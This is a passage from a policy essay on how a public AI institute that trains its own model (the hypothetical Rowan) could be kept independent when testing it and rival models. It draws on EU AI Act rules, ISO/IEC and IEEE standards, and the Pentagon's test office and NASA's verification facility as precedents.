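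Bodies that already check products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them for now, but must apply for full approval under the AI Act by late January 2028. The independence rules still apply, because a body may do this only if somebody has already checked that it meets the main conditions of Article 31, including independence from competitors.

### When the maker or a public authority does the checking

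Article 31's strict rules have limited reach because notified bodies check only some high-risk systems. Under Article 43, the makers of most systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and education, assess their own products. If Tarn adapted Rowan to screen job applicants, Tarn would be responsible for checking it under EU law.

The rules differ for biometric systems, which identify or classify people by features such as their faces. A maker that has fully applied the EU's official standards can either check its own system or hire a notified body to do so. If the standards do not exist or the maker has not fully applied them, it must use a notified body.

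A public authority takes over that job if the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution. For EU institutions this is the European Data Protection Supervisor, and for the others it is usually a national data protection authority. These authorities have strong legal independence and do not sell face recognition. But each also supervises the system once it is in use, so it reviews its own work even though it did not build the system. If the system later proves unlawful, the authority may have to admit that its assessment was wrong.

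The 2026 amendments could have created a similar problem at the AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems built on general-purpose models. They made the office responsible for the outside assessments that some of these systems, mostly biometric ones, need before going on sale. But the Commission must assign these assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The maker pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the work if the body does it badly. A company may still complain that its regulator chose the notified body, but that body must be independent of the company's competitors.

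None of this applies to Larch or Rowan as general-purpose models, which the Commission oversees instead. Any outside experts it appoints to evaluate such models must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Tarn's scientists would therefore not qualify, even to evaluate a model unrelated to Rowan.

### The rules for inspectors, laboratories and certifiers

Outside the AI Act, an institute that wants others to trust its results can seek accreditation against international standards, which cover impartiality as well as competence. Different standards apply to different kinds of judgement. The details below come from the 2012 editions of ISO/IEC 17020 and 17065, the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025 and the 2016 edition of IEEE 1012. Standards bodies revise these documents, so an institute should check the details against the edition its accreditor uses.

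**Inspection.** ISO/IEC 17020 covers bodies that examine a product and use professional judgement to decide whether it meets requirements. It divides them into three types:

| Type | Link to the makers of what it inspects | Whom it may inspect for |
|---|---|---|
| A | None: it does not design, make, supply, own, use or maintain such items | Anyone |
| B | A separate, identifiable part of an organisation that does | Only its own organisation |
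| C | Part of an organisation that does, and not necessarily a separate part | Anyone |

Type A is what most people mean by an independent inspector. Accreditors usually apply the ban to the whole kind of item that the body inspects, so Tarn could not be Type A for medical AI even if it inspected only Larch. It could be Type B for Rowan or Type C for both. A Type C body must keep design and inspection responsibilities adequately separate, and normally no one may both design and inspect the same item.

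Moving Rowan into a separate company would not by itself make Tarn Type A. The standard also rules out shared owners, board members and senior managers who could influence an inspection. This is a sensible test for public bodies. Two agencies can both belong to the state without a conflict, but they fail if one minister can tell the first to treat the second leniently.

ISO/IEC 17025, which covers testing and other laboratories that produce measurements, is more permissive. It does not sort laboratories into types by independence, and it allows a manufacturer to own one. The laboratory must continually look for risks to its impartiality, including those from its owners and relationships, and show how it removes or reduces them. It must not let commercial or financial pressure affect its work. It must also estimate its measurement error and, where possible, compare its results with those of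 other laboratories.

That comparison with other laboratories is probably the most useful safeguard for Tarn. If Tarn finds that Rowan answers 90% of a set of medical questions correctly and two other laboratories find 84%, Tarn has to explain the difference. But accreditation shows only that a laboratory can carry out a test properly, not that it chose the right test.

**Certification.** ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. A certifier, and every other part of the same legal entity, may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain a product that it certifies. It also may not provide consultancy to its clients. The person who decides on a certificate must not have carried out the evaluation. People with different interests in the work must be able to monitor the certifier's impartiality.

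Tarn therefore cannot certify Rowan. The standard does not forbid outright its certifying Larch, which Tarn did not make, but Tarn would have to show that it had dealt with the risk of bias against a competitor. The standard is weak here because it was written mainly to guard against certifiers who are too friendly to the product, whereas Aldine would worry about one that was too hostile.

### Three kinds of independence in software checking

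IEEE 1012, a standard from an American engineering association, sets out how to check software and the systems around it during development. It divides the checkers' independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. Jackson and colleagues suggest this kind of work, known as independent verification and validation, as a model for AI. They also list the random assignment of evaluators as a subject for research.

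Technical independence means that the checkers did not help develop the system and that they form their own view of the problem it is meant to solve. They should use their own tools where they can, and test any they share with the developers. If Tarn's testers used the training team's software to mark Rowan's answers, a bug in that software could hide the same fault from both teams.

Managerial independence means an organisation separate from the developers and their managers is responsible for the checking. It chooses what to examine, how and when, and reports problems without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they cannot divert or cut it to stop an awkward test.

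The strongest form, which the standard calls classical, combines all three kinds of independence and is meant for systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The standard also describes weaker forms, including checking by staff within the developer's organisation. Tarn can therefore use it to describe honestly how independent its testers are of Rowan's builders. A team with its own staff and tools but no budget of its own has technical but not financial independence, so Tarn should not simply call it "independent".

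By this standard, Tarn would be fully independent when it tested Larch, because it shares no staff, management or budget with Aldine. The three tests cover only the checker's separation from the developer, not whether the checker sells a competing product.

### What the Tarn Institute may do

The competition row assumes that Tarn sells Rowan, has a dominant position and controls hospitals' access to rival products. "Safeguards" means the work is allowed only if Tarn manages the conflict.

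| Rule | Judging Rowan | Judging Larch | Advising on the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU competition rulings | Safeguards: the same criteria as for rivals | Barred if Tarn also sets the requirements, otherwise safeguards | Allowed if others decide |
| AI Act, as a notified body | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| AI Act, as a notifying authority | Barred | Barred | Safeguards |
| AI Act, as a market surveillance authority | Probably barred in practice | Safeguards | Safeguards |
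| ISO/IEC 17020, inspection | Safeguards, as Type B or C | Safeguards, as Type C | Allowed |
| ISO/IEC 17025, testing | Safeguards | Safeguards | Allowed |
| ISO/IEC 17065, certification | Barred | Safeguards | Allowed, but no consultancy for clients |
| IEEE 1012, software checking | Safeguards: its own staff, managers and budget | Allowed | Not covered |

Tarn could lawfully run an accredited laboratory, measure both models and publish the results. It could not use the same measurements to certify Rowan, or to issue an official assessment of either product under the AI Act. The rules become stricter as more depends on the result. That seems right, because a hospital can get a second opinion on a measurement, but Aldine cannot sell its software without the official assessment.

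Most of what AISI and CAISI do falls under the more lenient rules, because they do not pass or fail models. Professional standards would bind them only if they sought accreditation or if a law or contract required it. But if a government required models to pass their tests before being sold, they would face much stricter rules, and an institute that had already trained its own model would find it hard to comply.

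The rules in the table are least strict about advice on standards. Under Article 31, notified bodies are even expected to take part in standards work or at least keep up with it. This makes sense for a body that sells nothing, but Tarn could benefit considerably from sitting on a standards committee. Suppose it also built a face recognition system. Once an official standard existed and Tarn had fully applied it, Tarn could check the system itself instead of hiring a notified body. It would then have helped write the conditions for avoiding an outside examiner, and none of these rules would have required it to recuse itself.

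## Separating testers from builders inside one institution

A government might still keep both roles in one institution, perhaps because the country has too few specialists for two. Suppose the invented Tarn Institute trains Rowan and tests it alongside Aldine's Larch. Tarn's founders would need internal rules to protect its testers from its builders. The American armed forces and NASA have relied on such rules for decades, and the recent history of the Pentagon's test office shows how they can fail.

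### Two offices that judge their own organisation's work

The US Department of Defense both buys weapons and decides whether they work. In Vietnam it issued M16 rifles that jammed in combat, and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York later did badly in tests. In 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to oversee tests of new weapons under realistic combat conditions. The Army, Navy and Air Force still run most of the tests. The director's office reviews their plans, may send observers, and reports its own conclusions to the secretary of defense and Congress.

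NASA checks its own software in a similar way. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, outside reviewers recommended more independent checking, and in 1993 NASA opened a facility for it in Fairmont, West Virginia. Analysts there examine the software of NASA's most important missions while engineers are still writing it. The mission's managers must give the analysts the code and respond to every problem they report, but may decide to accept a problem without fixing it.

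The facility has the three kinds of independence that IEEE 1012 describes. NASA's safety office pays for its work and can add missions for it to check. However, the Goddard Space Flight Center, which builds spacecraft, manages the facility, so analysts who check a Goddard mission are judging the work of the centre that manages them.

### Separate heads and appointments

Tarn's chief tester and the head of its model programme should be different people, and neither should hire, promote or dismiss the other. This stops the builders from rewarding a lenient tester. It does little to prevent pressure from Tarn's chief executive, who is in charge of both and wants Rowan to succeed. Somebody outside Tarn should therefore appoint the chief tester, who should be able to go to Tarn's board or to parliament without asking permission.

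The law reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* makes the Pentagon's test director independent of the officials who buy weapons. The director may speak to the secretary of defense without anyone else's approval. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and must choose on fitness for the job rather than party. The president can dismiss the director at any time but must tell both houses of Congress why. This protects the director less than a fixed term would, but it makes a quiet dismissal difficult.

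Having separate heads for testing and building adds little to the salary bill but slows some decisions, because the two will sometimes disagree about whether Rowan is ready and somebody will have to settle it.

This safeguard fails most easily when the post has no permanent holder. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, put Carroll Quade in temporary charge of the test office. Quade was then the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation (Breaking Defense, 2025). He knew the subject, but he came from one of the services whose weapons the office judges. The Senate confirmed a permanent director, Amy Henninger, that December (Breaking Defense, *Senate confirms Coast Guard’s new top admiral, other key DOD officials*, 2025). She took office on 23 March 2026 (DOT&E, *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*), so Quade had led the office for about ten months.

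Tarn's rules could name a deputy who takes over automatically, and forbid anyone on the building side to fill in. The Pentagon office used to have senior deputies who provided continuity between directors, but it abolished their posts in the 2025 reorganisation.

### A reserved budget

Testers also need a budget that the builders cannot spend. Reserving it keeps Tarn from covering Rowan's overruns out of testing funds, and keeps the chief executive from cutting the testers' money after an unwelcome report. NASA's projects used to pay for software checks themselves, so a manager who was short of money could buy fewer of them. Once the safety office funded the checks centrally, managers no longer had that incentive to cut them.

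This wastes some money, since Tarn cannot spend it elsewhere in years with less testing to do. A fixed sum that rises with inflation is safer than a fixed share of Rowan's budget, say 5%. A share would let testing grow with the model, but the testers would then gain from a bigger Rowan and lose money if they persuaded Tarn to abandon it.

A reserved budget does not protect a test office from the people who set that budget. The president has to list the Pentagon test office's costs separately in the annual budget, but this did not prevent cuts in 2025. In a memo dated 27 May, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. He ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior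 leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows how many civilian posts each part of the office had before and after the memo:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
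| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the office's size before the cuts differ. A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, and says the cuts totalled about 74% of staff and almost 80% of the budget.

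The office also dropped programmes from its oversight list, which fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that one of the tests the office gave up was the operational testing of the Army's new rifle. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 3 before the cuts to 5.8 in June 2025, on GAO's figures. With 45 posts and the same list, there would be 3.8 per post.

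Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with unrecorded faults. They have an interest in saying so, but the figures support their concern. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

The motive for the cuts is disputed. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites anonymous sources who said that the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project, had helped trigger them. A defence official told CNN (2025) that the office had never meant to slow the project down. If the anonymous sources are right, the office lost most of its staff partly because it planned to carry out its oversight role.

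Congress responded by amending the law. The secretary of defense must now request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties, and must fund contracts with outside research centres that help it. Lawmakers also praised the office in a statement accompanying a spending bill, though Capaccio notes that it was not binding. The administration nevertheless proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. The secretary both writes the request and decides how much is enough, so Tarn's founding law should specify an amount, such as the cost of fully testing four models a year.

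### Separate staff and access to data

The testers should be able to see everything the builders have, including Rowan's training data and the records of failed training runs, but the builders should not see the test questions or draft findings. Otherwise, test questions might end up in the training data, as happened by accident at the Beijing Academy. Separate offices and managers also reduce the milder pressure testers feel when criticising the work of people they see every day.

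The Pentagon's director of operational testing has a legal right to all the department's records and data that the job requires. The director may advise on developmental testing, which helps engineers improve a weapon while they build it, but the law forbids making the director responsible for it. The director therefore does not have to judge a weapon that the office helped to fix.

NASA's analysts, by contrast, start early, because a fault is much cheaper to repair before the rest of the software depends on it. They stay independent by reporting problems but not fixing them. Tarn could combine the two methods. Its builders would run their own tests throughout training, and the independent testers would read those results but save their own tests for the finished model.

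The roles were combined partly so that testers could learn from building, and strict separation gives up some of that benefit. Tarn can recover part of it by letting builders move into testing, as long as they stay away from any version of Rowan they worked on. Moves from testing to building are riskier, because a tester who hopes to join the model team has a reason to judge its model leniently.

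A right to data is also of limited use if somebody else controls the computers. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit contractor, managed the Pentagon office's test data. The memo ended the contractor's support, and GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to the data for about two months. The office also lost some of the secure rooms where staff could work on classified programmes. Tarn's testers should keep their own copy of Rowan and its records on computers the model team cannot switch off.

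### Tests fixed in advance

Before Rowan is finished, the testers should write down which tests they will run, how many attempts the model gets, how they will mark the answers and what counts as a serious failure. Then they won't be tempted to choose tests after seeing which ones Rowan passes.

Tarn can do this without revealing the questions. It runs the test plan through a standard program that produces a short code, called a hash, and publishes the code. Changing one word of the plan would produce a different code, and nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the plan. After the tests, Tarn shows the plan to an auditor, who runs the same program and checks that the codes match. The auditor then knows that nobody has changed the plan since Tarn published the code, but not whether the plan was any good.

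American law does not allow operational testing of a major weapon to begin until the director has approved the test plan, including its funding, in writing. The director's annual report must also assess any waivers of the requirements or departures from them. Tarn needs a similar record of changes, because a plan for testing AI can go out of date within weeks. If somebody discovers a new way around Rowan's safeguards, the testers should add it to the plan and record the date, the reason and whether anyone had already seen Rowan's results.

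Builders can sometimes avoid the test altogether, which is the more serious weakness. The Pentagon has a fast-track route for new weapons, the "middle tier" of acquisition. In 2024 Congress gave the test office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on its list (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). The office's staff worried that the services might choose the fast track to escape testing. Tarn could similarly avoid testing by releasing Rowan to a few thousand officials as a "preview" or a "research version". The rule should therefore cover every version that anyone outside the model team uses, whatever Tarn calls it.

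### Outside tests of the institute's own model

Internal rules can reduce the pressure testers face from colleagues, but only outside testers are free of it. At least one outside body, such as a university or another country's AI institute, should therefore test every version of Rowan that Tarn releases. Someone other than Tarn's chief executive should choose that body and guarantee its right to publish its findings.

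This takes money and time, and Tarn has to show the outsider confidential material. The outsider also has to be competent enough to do the work. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear explosives, can review each other's designs because the government pays for two sets of designers. A small country with one AI institute would have to look abroad for a reviewer.

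Outside testers can become lenient too. If two institutes regularly test each other's models, each may hesitate to publish a harsh report shortly before its own model is due for review. Choosing the outside tester at random from a list of qualified bodies makes such favours harder to return. Tarn should also publish the outside tester's results beside its own, because the difference between them is the best available evidence of favouritism.

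### A duty to publish

Tarn should have to publish its findings on Rowan by a fixed date, in the same form as its findings on Larch. This rule protects the testers from pressure to withhold a bad result or delay it until after the launch.

American law has a clever version of this for major weapons. The Pentagon cannot move to full production until the director's report has reached Congress. The report does not have to be favourable, so the director cannot veto a weapon. Under such a rule, a minister who wanted Rowan released by the spring would have a reason to rush the report, which is another argument for fixing the tests in advance.

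The director must also produce an annual report by 31 January. It goes simultaneously to Congress, the secretary of defense and the officials who buy weapons, so none of them can edit it before the others see it. If the full report contains restricted information, there must also be an unrestricted version.

Publishing findings about exploitable weaknesses can help attackers. Tarn could put such details in a confidential annex and publish the score and the general nature of the problem. But whoever decides which details are too dangerous to publish could also use the annex to hide embarrassing findings.

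The Pentagon office now faces this suspicion. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) was due in January but is dated March. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the director, Henninger, ordered the removal. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

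The worry has some basis, because AI models are good at combining scattered facts. But many of the files were still at their old addresses on 17 August, and anyone who knew the address could open them. The removal would therefore have hidden the files from ordinary readers but hardly hindered a foreign intelligence service. POGO also argues that the removal appears to break the law, which requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. If Babel's account is right, the chief tester herself gave the order, so keeping testers independent of builders will not by itself make them open about their work.

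A duty to publish also does not guarantee that a report is useful. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that earlier reports let readers tell the good weapons from the bad, but that later ones mostly did not. Tarn's rules should therefore set the minimum content of each report, such as the result of every planned test for every model. They should also set a written deadline for publication, which NIST's AI centre did not have when it stopped issuing its reports on particular models.

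### Recusal and a route of appeal

No one who helped build a version of Rowan should test it, choose its tests or approve the report. The rule should extend to standards committees, since rules set outside Tarn might let its model team help write a standard that Rowan will have to meet. American law similarly bars a weapon's manufacturer from most operational testing. The drawback is that the rule excludes the people who know the model best, although Tarn's testers can still interview them.

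Recusal does more about conflicts of interest from people's past work than about those from their career hopes. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that the military staff who test weapons "ultimately answer to the service" that wants the weapons. Their next promotion depends on that service. At Tarn, the chief tester should decide testers' pay and promotion without input from the model team.

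Aldine needs a different protection, in case Tarn marks Larch unfairly low. It should get two weeks to read a draft report, correct mistakes and add a comment that Tarn has to print. If Aldine still disagrees, an outside panel could order Tarn to repeat a test, but could not stop publication. The Pentagon's rules on comments are a good model. The director asks the military departments for comments on the annual report, sets the deadline and prints what they send as an appendix, but can publish without their comments if they are late.

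Appeals take time, and a large company can afford to contest everything. Appeals also bias results upwards, because companies complain only about results that are too low. Suppose Tarn makes honest mistakes in ten results, with five 4 points too low and five 4 points too high, so that the errors cancel out on average. If companies appeal against the five low results and the panel corrects them, the ten results will be 2 points too high on average. The panel can reduce this bias by also rechecking a random sample of results that nobody has challenged.

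### A trigger for splitting the institute

All these rules depend on somebody enforcing them, and a government that is proud of Rowan may not want to admit that they have failed. Congress took 13 years to break up the Atomic Energy Commission after it first separated its regulators internally. Tarn's founding law could shorten the argument by stating in advance when the testing division must become a separate body. No public AI institution seems to have such a clause. For Tarn, it might apply if:

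- a manager changes or withholds a finding about Rowan;
- the chief tester's post stays vacant for six months;
- companies come to need Tarn's approval before they can sell a model;
- comparisons with outside tests repeatedly favour Rowan.

A trigger like this makes it harder to delay a decision just because the timing is inconvenient. But it also makes recruitment harder, since staff may not know whom they will work for in two years, and it could break up a sound institution over a false alarm. The institution could therefore split by default unless parliament votes against it within, say, three months.

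People will also learn to stay just short of the limit. A minister could appoint an acting head of testing after five months, or Tarn could cancel an outside test that might go badly. The clause should count time under an acting head as a vacancy and a cancelled test as a bad result. A split is also easier if the testers have had their own budget, contracts and computers from the start, because it then mostly changes whom they report to.

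### How to detect favouring

Suppose Tarn and an outside tester each score ten models on how often they refuse dangerous requests, with 100 the best score. Tarn gives Rowan 78 and the outside tester gives it 71. The nine rival models average 80 from Tarn and 79 from the outside tester.

Tarn was 7 points more generous than the outsider to Rowan, but it was also 1 point more generous to the rivals, perhaps because its questions were slightly easier. Rowan's excess is the difference between the two gaps:

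(78 − 71) − (80 − 79) = 6 points

The same 6 points could appear if Tarn marked Rowan honestly and Rowan's rivals too harshly, so the calculation measures how much Tarn favours Rowan relative to those rivals.

Six points is less significant than it sounds, because the rivals' gaps vary a good deal around their average. The nine gaps might be −4, −3, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, which average 1. In that case, Tarn was almost as generous to one rival as to Rowan, though it had no reason to favour that rival.

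If Tarn is honest and the gaps are due to luck, each of the ten models is equally likely to have the largest gap, so Rowan will have it one time in ten. An overseer who accused Tarn whenever Rowan had the largest gap would then wrongly accuse an honest institute in a tenth of rounds. With this much scatter, the true excess could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 14 points.

Repeating the comparison with new questions helps because the same model is unlikely to have the largest gap by luck every time. The chance of Rowan doing so is one in 100 for two particular rounds and one in 1,000 for three. If the excess still averaged 6 points after four rounds with similar scatter, the plausible range would narrow to about 2 to 10 points, and luck would no longer be a good explanation.

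Even a biased institute will not put its own model first every time, so a trigger needs some tolerance. One possible rule is that Rowan may have the largest gap in at most two of five rounds. An honest Tarn would break this rule less than 1% of the time. If Tarn favoured Rowan by 6 points, Rowan would have the largest gap in about 60% of rounds, and Tarn would break the rule about two times in three. The rule would usually miss a bias of 1 or 2 points.

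These figures assume the rounds are independent. If Tarn reuses its questions and some happen to suit Rowan, three bad rounds are one coincidence counted three times. Five rounds also take two and a half years at two a year, and Tarn may have replaced Rowan twice by then.

Repeated rounds can rule out luck, but they can't show whether Tarn meant to help Rowan. To find the cause, the outsider can run Tarn's questions on all ten models. If Rowan still gets 78 and the rivals' scores barely change, the marking is sound and Rowan's advantage comes from Tarn's choice of questions, which may be innocent. If Rowan drops to 72 and the rivals' scores don't change, the overseer should look at how Tarn ran and marked the test.

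### Warning signs

An overseer can check several things without any knowledge of AI, and without waiting for five rounds of tests.

| Warning sign | What to check | A possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained silence | The date of the last report against the published schedule | A security review, or too few staff |
| Late changes of test | The log of changes, and whether anyone had already seen Rowan's results | A faulty question, or a new method of attack |
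| Missing results for the institute's own models | Whether Rowan has a result for every test that its rivals took | Rowan cannot do the task, for example because it does not handle images |
| Vacant posts | How long the post has been empty, and where the acting head came from | A slow search for a good candidate |

Because each sign can have an innocent reason, the overseer should ask for the reason in writing and check it. Several signs at once deserve more attention. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon's test office had gone about ten months with an acting head, published its annual report late and lost half its civilian posts. No public evidence shows that anybody changed a verdict on a weapon, but Congress had good grounds to ask about the office well before its reports disappeared in July. The House has since considered a 2027 defence bill with a section on the office's deputy directors,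 according to Bill Sponsor, but the bill had not become law by early December.

Missing results are probably the most revealing sign for an institute like Tarn, because they can raise a score without anyone falsifying an answer. Suppose Larch has results for all 40 of Tarn's tests, but Rowan has results for only 31, with an average of 78. If Rowan would have averaged 50 on the other nine, its average over all 40 would be about 72, close to the outsider's 71.
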